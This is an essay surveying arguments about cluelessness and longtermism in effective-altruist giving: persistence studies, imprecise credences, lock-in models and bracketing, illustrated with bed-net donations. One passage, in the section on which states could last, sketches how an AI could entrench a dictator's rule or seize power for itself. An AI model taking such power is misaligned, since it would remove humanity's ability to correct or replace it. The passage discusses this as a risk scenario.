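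Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) is one of the best-known studies of long-lasting effects. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish forced more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside the boundary of this system with places just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

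*Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, describes a pattern that lasted even longer. German towns whose inhabitants murdered Jews during the Black Death (1348 to 1350) had more anti-Semitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. But the link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, so some places did lose the trait.

By contrast, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland's *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011) found that the huge US bombing campaign had no robust adverse effects on local consumption, poverty, literacy, infrastructure or population density by 2002. The paper compared 584 districts that had been bombed more or less heavily. Because the heavily bombed districts might already have differed from the others, it also used each district's distance from the old border between North and South Vietnam to isolate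 the effect of the bombs.

The evidence for persistence may be weaker than it looks. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a historical variable and a modern outcome can match across a map by chance, and ordinary statistical tests treat each place as independent evidence. The economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 persistence studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Kelly replaced the historical variable with spatial noise, meaning random numbers that are similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern outcomes better than the historical variable did. When Kelly replaced the modern outcomes with noise, the historical variable could still appear to explain the noise at high levels of statistical significance.

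That is a serious criticism of the literature, but it shows only that many of these studies can't establish whether effects fade. The studies are also limited because they all compare places. If a bombed district regains its population because people move in from elsewhere, the country's total population hasn't recovered. An effect that spread evenly across the world wouldn't show up in these comparisons.

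### What fading would mean for nets

Suppose nonetheless that the systematic side effects of nets halve every fifty years. Their total is then about 72 times their size in the first year, with half of it falling within fifty years and three-quarters within a century. This would make the total much easier to estimate, because researchers could ignore effects in the twenty-third century and try to estimate those of the next few decades with ordinary demography and economics.

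Knowing that side effects fade wouldn't be enough to tell whether the nets do more good than harm. A side effect that starts at −0.2 units a year would total about −14, enough to outweigh a target effect of +10. It also isn't obvious that the effect on population would halve. If families have just enough children to replace themselves, one extra person today means roughly one extra person in every later generation, unless crowding or parents' choices push the number back down.

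Side effects that act through a lock-in event also have little time to fade if the event comes soon. One participant in the EA Forum thread suggested that saving lives slightly increases the population, which slightly speeds up technological progress and so raises the risk from AI. Suppose that a large net donation would, at full strength, shift the chance of a good lock-in by 2 in 100,000, in either direction, and that the difference between a good and a bad lock-in is again worth a million units. The shift is then worth 20 units. If its strength halves every fifty years and the lock-in happens in twenty years, 76% of it remains, worth about 15 units, which is still more than the target effect of 10. If the lock-in happens in five hundred years, about a thousandth remains, worth 0.02 units.

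Once lock-in happens, the effects stop halving unless something later undoes it, a possibility the philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled. A donor who relies on fading therefore has to believe either that no lock-in will happen in the next century or so, or that nets have almost no systematic influence on the outcome of any lock-in.

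## The view that side effects leave the total undetermined

Some side effects of nets may have a definite direction and still be at work when a lock-in event happens. A donor who accepts this has to weigh them against the children's lives. Andreas Mogensen argues that nobody can do this when comparing one particular pair of charities, and Anthony DiGiovanni argues the same for any two actions. Both conclude that the evidence leaves the sign of the total undetermined, so someone who judges only by total consequences can't justify a preference.

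### Mogensen's comparison of two charities

In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia, to pretend to fight crime in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The event cost about $105,000. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the Against Malaria Foundation could have saved about 23 young children with that money. The philosopher Peter Singer questions such spending because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that saving a life is better only if all else is equal.

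He argues that all else is far from equal, and that almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from the long run. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in 100 million, so the estimate implies a very large number of future people:

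100 million lives × 100 million = 10¹⁶ lives

On that figure, a donation that saved one child and raised the risk of extinction by one chance in 10¹⁶ would do as much expected harm as good. The calculation assumes that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life now, that extra happy people make the world better, and that a tiny change in probability matters in proportion to its size.

Next, Mogensen argues that our evidence doesn't justify precise probabilities for changes like these. Bed nets may affect population, economic growth and technology, and each of those may raise or lower the risk of extinction. A reasonable donor therefore has a set of probability distributions, called a representor, instead of a single one. People who think we should always settle on a best guess reject this step.

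Mogensen then claims that the donor's representor includes at least one distribution on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. Under maximality, one such distribution is enough to remove the preference for AMF. He thinks maximality has drawbacks but is plausible enough that we can't rule it out as the right rule.

Mogensen says he is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are true, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate our uncertainty. He doesn't recommend Make-A-Wish or call the two gifts equally good.

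The conclusion also concerns a choice between only two charities, and a third option can matter. Suppose that the donor's representor has two distributions, one on which population growth mostly does harm and one on which it mostly does good. The numbers are invented:

| | Growth mostly harmful | Growth mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| AMF | −20 | +50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 0 |
| Family planning | +15 | −30 |

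Maximality permits Make-A-Wish even though it isn't the best option in either column, because neither of the other options beats it in both. A stricter rule, called the liberal rule, permits only options that are best on at least one distribution, so it would exclude Make-A-Wish. Mogensen suggests that real choices may look like this, because some other charity probably works directly against whatever harm the nets might do. He isn't sure that such a charity exists, since programmes to slow population growth may fail or have large side effects of their own.

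Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that maximality would require anyone to support projects aimed directly at the far future. Nobody can watch such a project succeed over thousands of years, so donors must rely on intuitive guesses, and such guesses have a poor record where people could check them.

### How wide a reasonable range is

The weakest step is the claim about the width of the representor. Mogensen admits he can't prove it and that his argument rests "in large part on an appeal to intuition". He thinks the intuition is strong and common enough to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

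Evidence that leaves the chances open does not always justify a wide range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White formulated a simple rule under which a person's range should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce, another philosopher, found a counterexample. Someone draws a coin with a grey side and a black side from an urn. For every coin in the urn that lands grey 30% of the time, there is one that lands grey 70% of the time, and likewise for every other bias. The coin could have almost any bias, but the probability of grey should be exactly one half.

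In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, a participant used this coin to ask DiGiovanni whether a distribution belongs in the representor as long as the evidence doesn't exclude it, or only if it has positive support. DiGiovanni answered that his standard isn't exactly either of these, and that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, including people who use precise ones. He suggests setting probabilities in the ordinary way and, whenever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, keeping them all. He accepts a probability of one half for the coin, but the urn's contents come in matched pairs, and he thinks we have reasons to doubt that undiscovered side effects do.

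This standard leaves much room for disagreement, since a choice that seems arbitrary to one careful person may seem well supported to another. But for nets, the intuition is hard to resist once one accepts the enormous stakes. For the total to stay positive on Bostrom's figure, the evidence would have to rule out an increase in extinction risk of one chance in 10¹⁶ for each child saved, or show that nets lower the risk. No survey or trial comes close to doing either. Critics of Mogensen's conclusion have a better chance of resisting it if they question the stakes, the use of ranges or the decision rule.

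### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni published his argument as a series of essays in 2025 and restated it as three premises in June 2026. He often uses representors, but the argument doesn't depend on them or on any other formal model.

Under the normative premise, to prefer action A to action B because of their total consequences, one has to expect that an idealised version of oneself, who could work out all the possible consequences and add them up, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough to justify the preference.

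The conceptual premise is that when our understanding of A and B is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below B or equal to B. A and B are then incomparable. DiGiovanni rejects both single-number expected values here and the looser view that we should always make a best guess.

According to the empirical premise, our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions really is that coarse. If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other based on its total consequences.

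A donor can still act on other grounds, for example by avoiding lying because it is wrong or giving to AMF out of compassion for children with malaria. DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial altruism and any other outlook that gives weight to very distant effects. He says that we are "probably" clueless at present about every pair of actions, and that much better evidence and theories could change this.

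In September 2026, after the essay competition on his argument, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings, including one about the idealised self. He doesn't require a person to know what that self would conclude. If you had exactly as much reason to think it would arrive at +100 as at −100, and likewise for every other number and its negative, you should expect zero. Most of us have equal reason to expect heads or tails from a coin toss, even though a powerful enough reasoner could perhaps predict the result.

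Several of the essays had answered DiGiovanni by pointing out good impartial reasons to donate to effective charities. He doesn't deny that there are such reasons. A child's survival counts in favour of AMF, and the possible harms of a larger population count against it. But he thinks the balance of reasons favours neither side. Likewise, he calls a judgement arbitrary if, all things considered, we have no more justification for it than for a rival judgement, not just because it is informal or intuitive.

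DiGiovanni claims that we have real but ambiguous information about consequences we understand only in outline. We have reasons to think that they include weighty considerations on both sides, but we can't tell from the same information which side weighs more. He denies that his argument rests on mere possibility. Nets might cause a disaster that no one has imagined, but that alone is no reason to withhold a donation. Unlike a mere possibility, the evidence he describes has no exact counterpart to cancel it.

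The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that we face the same difficulties in much simpler decisions. Nobody has a precise model of everything a sandwich might do to the person eating it, and there are surely possibilities the eater has never considered, but it would be silly to suspend judgement about whether to eat it. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. Options become incomparable when the comparison between them depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We know how food works and have eaten many sandwiches, so any sensible way of filling in the details implies that the sandwich is good for the eater, with a value of perhaps 8 to 12 units. But DiGiovanni thinks the eater is as clueless as the donor about the sandwich's total consequences across all of future history.

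A critic's practical conclusions depend on which premise they reject. Someone who rejects the normative premise may be able to set aside the effects nobody can weigh, and will then probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who insists on best guesses has to include strange and speculative considerations as well as familiar ones, and can't go back to counting only the lives that nets save.

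### Where the imprecision comes from

DiGiovanni gives two reasons for such wide ranges. One is that we have to allow for considerations we haven't discovered, and the ones we have discovered may be a biased sample. People who like to act may more easily think of reasons a project would succeed, while cautious people may more easily think of ways it could go wrong. The ideas that occur to us also depend on our interests, whom we happen to talk to, and what the founders of our intellectual community cared about.

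Suppose that people campaigning for the welfare of digital minds have thought of ten equally weighty considerations, seven for the campaign and three against, and have missed a great many others. If they are equally likely to notice either kind, about 70% of the missing considerations should favour the campaign. If they are three times as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, the figure is about 44%. If they are three times as likely to notice an unfavourable one, it is about 88%. Campaigners who can't tell which of these cases is closest to the truth can't use their list to decide whether the missing considerations favour the campaign on balance.

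The campaigners could still infer the sign if they could put an upper bound on their bias. In this example, most of the missing considerations are favourable unless the campaigners notice favourable ones more than 2⅓ times as easily as unfavourable ones. Bias alone therefore doesn't leave the sign undetermined. DiGiovanni needs the stronger claim that we can't bound the bias tightly enough, and he supports it by pointing out how little we know about how ideas come to us.

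The other reason is that even the possibilities we have thought of are too coarse. We could try to cover every conceivable future by sorting futures into categories, for example by asking whether AI systems are sentient, whether the public sympathises with them and whether they cooperate with humans. But ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 categories, and twenty give more than a million. Nobody can think carefully about that many, so in practice the categories stay broad.

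In one category of possible futures that DiGiovanni describes, it is hard to tell whether an AI has feelings, most people want tight control over AIs unless they come to see them as persons, and hostile AIs cooperate more with people who treat them well. Even someone who knew that the future would fall into this category couldn't say whether the campaign was a good idea. If the extra cooperation is worth between 0 and 40 units and weaker control does between 10 and 30 units of harm, the total is anywhere from −30 to +30. Narrowing that range requires knowing how much more the AIs would cooperate and how much control people would give up, which the category doesn't specify.

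### Discoveries that reversed a verdict

DiGiovanni also appeals to history. If people have often discovered that a project they thought good was harmful, or the reverse, we should expect more such discoveries. Philosophers call this inference from past mistakes to present ones a pessimistic induction.

DiGiovanni's clearest example is a campaign that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed animals by persuading people to eat less beef. Some people will eat chicken instead, and it takes a hundred or more chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. If chickens suffer anything like as much as cattle, the campaign probably increases suffering. DiGiovanni thinks many people who care about animals changed their minds about such campaigns when they learned this.

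Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI are a more disputed case. The people who issued them wanted developers to be careful, but the warnings may also have drawn attention to how powerful the technology could be and encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the very long-run future. These people might have promoted Christianity, perhaps by force, because they had no idea how much good the scientific revolution would do. A participant in the question-and-answer session added the example of gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while trying to achieve eternal life. They could hardly have given a sensible probability to modern warfare.

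Ben West, another participant, doubted that there are many clear reversals and asked for cases in which people were confident that something was good until one consideration made them confident that it was bad. Tremlett and DiGiovanni record his objections to the proposed examples. West thought that most people who issued the early AI warnings already knew the warnings might do harm. Bostrom was calling this sort of risk an "attention hazard" in 2011, and at a conference in 2015 someone told West that a leading AI safety institute was doing more harm than good for this reason. West had also read about the chicken problem in a 2007 essay. He thought people had misjudged risks they knew about, rather than being unaware of them.

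West added that effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding the next crucial consideration but have mostly stopped. Compared with 2016, he mainly sees more precise versions of the same ideas at their conferences. He acknowledges that they may just be bad at looking, or that the next big surprise may not have arrived yet.

DiGiovanni replied that someone can know about a danger in outline and still give it too little weight because they haven't seen how it would come about. He counts such cases as evidence for his view. He also thinks West's standard is too strict, since careful people are rarely confident about the far future. If a new consideration turns a very uncertain "probably good" into a very uncertain "probably bad", the earlier judgement still wasn't robust.

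The reply is fair, but it makes the induction weaker. Misjudging a known risk is a familiar error, and a forecaster can respond by giving known risks more weight. Even a high rate of reversals wouldn't put the sign in doubt. Suppose a project looks worth +10 and one in five such judgements has the wrong sign, so there is a 20% chance that the project is really worth −10. Its expected value is 8 − 2 = +6, so it is still worth doing.

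Reversals are a much greater threat if the new consideration is also far larger than the old ones. Effective altruists have met several considerations this large. Someone who starts out worrying about poverty learns that farmed animals outnumber people, then that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and then that future beings could outnumber them all. If there is a 20% chance of one more step of this kind, worth 1,000 units for or against the project, the +10 hardly matters, and the total depends mostly on whether the step is more likely to be good or bad. The history of such steps is short, and nearly all of it comes from one small community over a few decades. It is some evidence that more steps are coming, but little evidence about whether they will favor the project.

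### Why a small known benefit does not break the tie

A donor might accept all this and still want to give. The donor could argue that the known benefit of the nets should decide the matter, because nobody can tell whether the side effects are good or bad.

Suppose that the known benefit is +6 and that the side effects have an expected value of anything between −55 and +55. The total is between −49 and +61, so its sign is undetermined. Now let the known benefit rise by 1, perhaps because the nets turn out to last longer, while the side effects stay the same:

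7 − 55 = −48

7 + 55 = +62

The total is now between −48 and +62, so its sign is still undetermined. The improvement makes the donation better on every distribution, but on some of them donating is still worse than keeping the money. Under maximality, the donor therefore still has no preference, and would prefer donating only if the known benefit exceeded 55.

Philosophers call this insensitivity to small improvements, or to "mild sweetening". One more unit would break a tie, but giving and keeping the money aren't tied here, even though the range for the side effects is symmetrical around zero. Treating that range as zero would mean assuming again that the side effects cancel out.

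Both ends of the range from −49 to +61 already include the known benefit of 6 units. A donor who finds that the range doesn't settle whether to give, and then gives because of the 6 units, is counting them twice.

Insensitivity to small improvements makes DiGiovanni's sweeping conclusion less strange. It would be an incredible coincidence if every action had exactly the same expected value, but actions can be incomparable without any such coincidence, because their ranges can differ in countless ways and still overlap. The same insensitivity applies to probabilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, questions whether we must always call one outcome more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely. He imagines someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe, and who gives some weight to an open letter supporting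 a pause, which has about 34,000 signatures. If the letter reaches 40,000, that is slightly more evidence for the pause. But if the new signatures only move the person's probability that a pause would help from a range of 35–65% to 36–66%, they still can't say that it is more likely to help than not.

Small improvements count when the options have the same side effects. If two net campaigns have the same side effects but one has a known benefit of 7 instead of 6, it is better by 1 on every distribution, and the donor should prefer it. But if the extra unit comes from saving more children, the side effects differ too, because the additional survivors also affect population and politics. If the side effects grow in proportion to the benefit, their range widens to about ±64 and the total runs from about −57 to +71, so its sign is still undetermined.

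Evidence about the side effects would help more. If researchers could narrow the range of side effects from ±55 to ±5, the original benefit of 6 would make the total positive, between +1 and +11. Otherwise, a donor who wants to act on the known benefit has to defend ignoring the side effects, which means no longer choosing by total consequences.

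## The view that aiming at lock-in lets the intended effect decide

A donor who can't estimate the side effects could instead look for a target effect larger than the side effects' whole range. In the last example, a known benefit of more than 55 units would have settled the choice. No net campaign has a benefit that large, but preventing a bad lock-in event might, because its target effect is the difference between two futures for everyone who will ever live.

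Supporters of this approach think it also makes forecasting easier. If the event is only a few decades away, a donor only has to predict how a project will affect those decades, because the result then lasts by itself. It may also be easier to judge whether the effect is good or bad. Judging whether preventing extinction is good mainly requires asking whether it is good that humanity survives, while judging whether bed nets are good for the distant future requires working out how they affect population, how that affects technology, and how that affects the risk of catastrophe.

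### The argument from persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill defend this view against what they call the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference between our options shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects matter most. They agree that the hypothesis is true of some decisions. The figures below come from the June 2021 version of their paper. The newest version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

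The argument concerns attractor states, which the paper calls persistent states. Suppose there are two, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon settle into one. If we can act now to make the better one more likely, the expected effect lasts as long as the states do. Whether any real option fits this description is an empirical question, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that several do.

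Extinction is the simplest case. Humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time, and if we avoid extinction soon, we may survive for a very long time. If lives are good on average, survival is the better state. The paper values survival using three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. The highest, 10²⁴, gives some weight to space settlement and conscious digital minds, and the paper treats even this as conservative. The table shows the expected number of lives that $100 saves or adds on each estimate.

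| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The AI figures start from a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century. If $1 billion, well spent, prevents 1% of those catastrophes, it lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. At the same rate, $100 lowers it by one chance in a trillion. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ lives gives 100 expected lives saved.

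On the lowest estimate, only AI work beats the nets, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves, and they rely on expert opinion and their own judgement. They once regarded washing-out as the most serious objection to their view. By 2021, they thought the cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects were among the view's weakest points (*The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, 2021).

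Every row also leaves out side effects. The paper states it doesn't consider the long-run consequences of nets, and its figures for the other projects count only the reduction in the risk each project targets.

### Tarsney's model

How long an effect lasts can matter more than how large it is at any one time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of changing the future as the area between two curves, which show how well things go at each moment with and without the change. Even a very narrow gap between the curves can have a large area if it lasts for millions of years.

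In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney estimates such an area for a charity with $1 million to spend. The benchmark is a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life. That figure assumes that $3,000 saves a life, as GiveWell estimated for vitamin A supplements in 2021, and that each life saved is worth thirty healthy years. The alternative is research on reducing extinction risk, for example from new pathogens. The model counts only the benefits that this research produces after the year 3022.

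The first quantity in the model is p, the amount by which the research raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists in 3022. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, humanity could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this is much too low, since the first money spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average.

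The second quantity is v, the value at stake per year. If people stay on Earth in roughly today's numbers, v is 6 billion healthy years per year. Multiplying v by p gives 0.00012 healthy years, or about one hour. In expectation, then, spending the million dollars adds a total of about one hour of healthy life across all of humanity in each future year.

The third is r, the yearly rate of outside events that cancel the difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the difference lasts 1/r years on average. If people stay on Earth, the result is approximately:

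expected benefit = p × v ÷ r

At one hour a year, the research needs about 83 million years to match the benchmark's 10,000 healthy years, so r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million. Even if r were zero, the research would be worth only six times the benchmark, because Tarsney assumes that a civilisation confined to the solar system ends after 500 million years.

The results are very different if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement begins in 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people living around each star. The number of stars reached after t years, N(t), grows with the cube of time:

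expected benefit = p × ∫ (v + 300 million × N(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

While settlement is mostly within the Milky Way, the main term is proportional to 1/r⁴. A difference that lasts ten times as long is then worth about 10,000 times as much. Here is the value of the research as a multiple of the benchmark:

| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | Earth only | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
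| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the research breaks even if cancelling events occur at a rate of about 1.35 in 10,000 a year, or one every 7,400 years. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.7%. Tarsney reports that other estimates are lower but generally imply at least 1 in 10,000 a year. If risks like these continued forever, the research would be worth at best about three times the benchmark, and could be worth far less.

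A higher value of p changes this result. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate implies that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 100 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. Their estimate covers only this century, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But if we use it in the Earth-only model, the project gains 60 healthy years per year and beats the benchmark if the difference lasts more than about 170 years. Much of the disagreement about lock-in is therefore about how well we can steer the future, although the future's length gets more attention.

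### Uncertainty and tiny probabilities

We don't know the true value of r, and Tarsney argues that a single estimate of it is misleading. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity ever settles space and, if it does, only a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million. The chance that both are true is one in a million. If they are, the research is worth 47 million times the benchmark, so this possibility alone adds 47 times the benchmark to the expected value.

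Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give these possibilities lower probabilities. He also allows a one-in-a-million chance that a spacefaring civilisation would use nearly all the energy of its stars to run happy simulated minds, and a one-in-100 chance that it would spread at 80% of the speed of light. The research is then worth at least 160 billion times the benchmark. One reviewer of his paper suggested that such scenarios might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

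The drawback of this reply is that it lets extremely unlikely events decide the matter. The research has about 2 chances in 100 trillion of making any difference, and most of its value depends on further assumptions that may also be very improbable. Many people doubt that it is reasonable to give up a sure benefit for such a gamble. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test if we maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it passes only because of these tiny probabilities. Someone more optimistic about p and space settlement would rely on them much less.

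The model uses single probabilities, and Tarsney suspects that longtermism would have more difficulty without them. Part of his argument could still work for a donor with a representor. If every distribution in the representor gives the favourable scenario at least a one-in-a-million chance and puts p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ or more, the research beats the benchmark on all of them. But p is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative. On any distribution where the research slightly raises the risk of extinction, the same enormous stakes count against it.

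Another worry is that a civilisation might survive without staying good. If civilisations drift between good and terrible institutions, saving one could have an expected value near zero. Tarsney takes this seriously but doubts that the good and bad periods would balance almost exactly. For a donor with a representor, the worry would remain even without that balance if some reasonable distributions favoured the good periods and others the bad.

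### Which states could last

Some states are much harder to undo than others. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for extinction, because later generations can reverse a reform or would have made it anyway. For example, if a campaign wins legal rights for digital minds in 2040, and another would have won them in 2050, the first campaign has brought those rights forward by ten years.

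Greaves and MacAskill, drawing on manuscripts by MacAskill and by Riedel, describe how advanced AI might make political arrangements much harder to undo. An authoritarian country that was well ahead in building superintelligence could use it to dominate the world. In the past, dictators have died, lost power to rivals or faced rebellions. An AI police force could stop a rebellion before it started, and an AI army could make a coup impossible. Before dying, the dictator could hand power to an AI with the same goals. Because software doesn't age and is easy to copy, the AI's rule could last as long as civilisation does. The rule of an AI that seized power for itself could last just as long.

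*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, extends the point to less extreme cases, arguing that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects on astronomical timescales. It recommends that altruists who care equally about all times also try to influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in over the coming century.

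Describing how a regime could last a million years is much easier than showing that one would. Nobody has observed an AI keep the same goals through thousands of upgrades, and a ruling AI might split into factions or meet a stronger civilisation. Still, the mechanism removes some of the main reasons past regimes ended, so the fact that they ended fairly quickly is only weak evidence that an AI-run regime would end too.

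The alternative also has to last, a condition Tarsney calls complement persistence. Suppose a donor prevents a permanent dictatorship in 2040, but the resulting free world has a 1% chance per century of falling into one later. The benefit then lasts about 10,000 years on average. If the other quantities matched those in Tarsney's example, this would be just long enough to beat the benchmark if space is settled, but far too short if it isn't.

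### Thorstad's objection

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that a few options may have enormous foreseeable benefits for the far future, but he thinks they are rare. One reason is that large lasting effects are usually very improbable. If an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of a benefit above fifty lives is less than one in a million. Astronomical benefits then add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad cites studies of historical persistence as evidence that most acts are like this.

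He also thinks that good and bad possibilities largely cancel out, because our evidence about the far future is so poor. Only a few studies have checked forecasts made even twenty or thirty years ahead, with mixed results. To show how much we should discount such forecasts, Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. We begin with an estimate of zero and then receive a noisy forecast, which we multiply by:

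D = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's errors ÷ variance of the true effects)

If the errors have 99 times the variance of the true effects, D is 1/100, and a forecast of +1,000 becomes an estimate of +10.

Finally, people can only choose options they have thought of. Thorstad imagines that treating seventeen particular children to prevent blindness, each on exactly the right day, would greatly improve the course of history. No donor could find those children, so an option like this doesn't make the far future decisive for someone choosing between half a dozen real charities.

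Thorstad's example of an option that may avoid all these problems is the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids that cost about $70 million. Extinction lasts, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and the US Congress already knew of a feasible way to run the search. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, but his own inputs don't give that figure. He assumes 10¹³ future lives, one impact by a large asteroid every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact causes extinction:

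10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

That is about $42,000 per life, even if early warning always prevented extinction. The $7 figure appears to leave out how rare the impacts are. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the cost falls to about 40 cents per life, so the search is still a good example for people who expect a large future. On the lowest estimate, though, nets save lives for less money.

Thorstad is more doubtful about work on AI and engineered pandemics, where the evidence is weaker and projects can backfire. He also argues that if the risk of catastrophe is high, preventing one disaster achieves little because another will probably follow, and that if the risk is low, a disaster will be hard to identify and prevent.

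Much of this is compatible with treating lock-in as an exception. Greaves and Tarsney themselves say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument supports only a rather minimal form of longtermism. A donor who can give to anything needs just one good option, so it doesn't matter if most of the others are poor. A bell curve also describes lock-in badly, because a project to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but any difference it does make is enormous.

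The dilemma is weaker if risk changes over time. Risk might be high during the invention of superintelligence and low for a very long time afterwards. Preventing a disaster now would then be both possible and extremely valuable. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against this "time of perils" hypothesis. But a donor doesn't have to be confident in it, because even a small chance that risk later becomes very low can provide most of the expected value, as in Tarsney's calculation.

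The discount D can't reverse the sign of a forecast either, and it would have to be tiny to change some of the rankings. With 10¹⁸ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI work has 40 million times the benefit of nets, so D would have to be below 1 in 40 million to put nets ahead. A value that small could be defensible for a guess about the next million years, but it is much harder to justify for a guess about the next twenty.

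Thorstad's objection would also help justify donating nets. If long-run effects mostly wash out, we can decide whether to donate by looking at the children's lives saved, and he suggests that this is why we aren't clueless in most everyday decisions. But the argument depends on starting from an estimate centred on zero, and people who believe in complex cluelessness deny that our evidence justifies one.

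### What the view has to assume

Neither the objection nor these replies address the side effects of work on lock-in. Tarsney sets them aside because he thinks longtermists and their critics mostly disagree about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. His model gives each project a single objective. He defends this by arguing that one of a project's objectives will usually be worth at least ten times as much as the others, so we can ignore the rest with little loss of accuracy.

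That is reasonable when the other effects are near-term ones, such as the jobs that a research grant creates. It is much less reasonable when a project also affects a second lock-in event, because the stakes may be equally large. Suppose that a project raises the chance of one good lock-in by p and changes the chance of another by q, and that each is worth V. The total is:

(p + q) × V

A longer or more populous future increases V, but the sign of the project's expected value depends only on p + q. If p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and q is −3 × 10⁻¹⁴, the project does harm in expectation, and a larger future makes the harm worse. The target effect can outweigh a child's life because V is enormous, but it has no such advantage over side effects that are also multiplied by V.

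The view therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that we can steer the chosen event, so that p is positive on every reasonable view of the evidence. The second is that our effects on everything else of similar importance are either small compared with p or known well enough to include in the total. Searching for asteroids comes close to meeting both, although it could encourage research into dangerous deflection methods. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that work on AI could do far more good, but both assumptions are much harder to defend there.

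## The view that only effects we can weigh should count

A donor can rarely be sure that a project pushes a lock-in event in the right direction, let alone that its other effects are small. But the donor may still be able to justify giving by accepting that side effects dominate the total effect and denying that they should guide the choice. GiveWell leaves out distant effects for practical reasons, whereas bracketing makes it a principle to decide by the consequences we can weigh and set aside those we can't.

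### Clifton's argument from reasons

Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sketched the idea in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*. A donor choosing between AMF and Make-A-Wish can sort the reasons into two groups. The direct reasons concern the children who would get nets or wishes. The flow-through reasons concern everything else, such as population, economic growth and the risk of catastrophe. For each charity:

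overall weight = weight of direct reasons + weight of flow-through reasons

The direct reasons favour AMF, and the donor can defend the weight given to them with GiveWell's evidence. Of the flow-through reasons, some favour AMF and others count against it, and the donor has no comparable way to weigh them. Clifton suggests giving all of the flow-through reasons zero weight, so that the donor decides based on the children alone.

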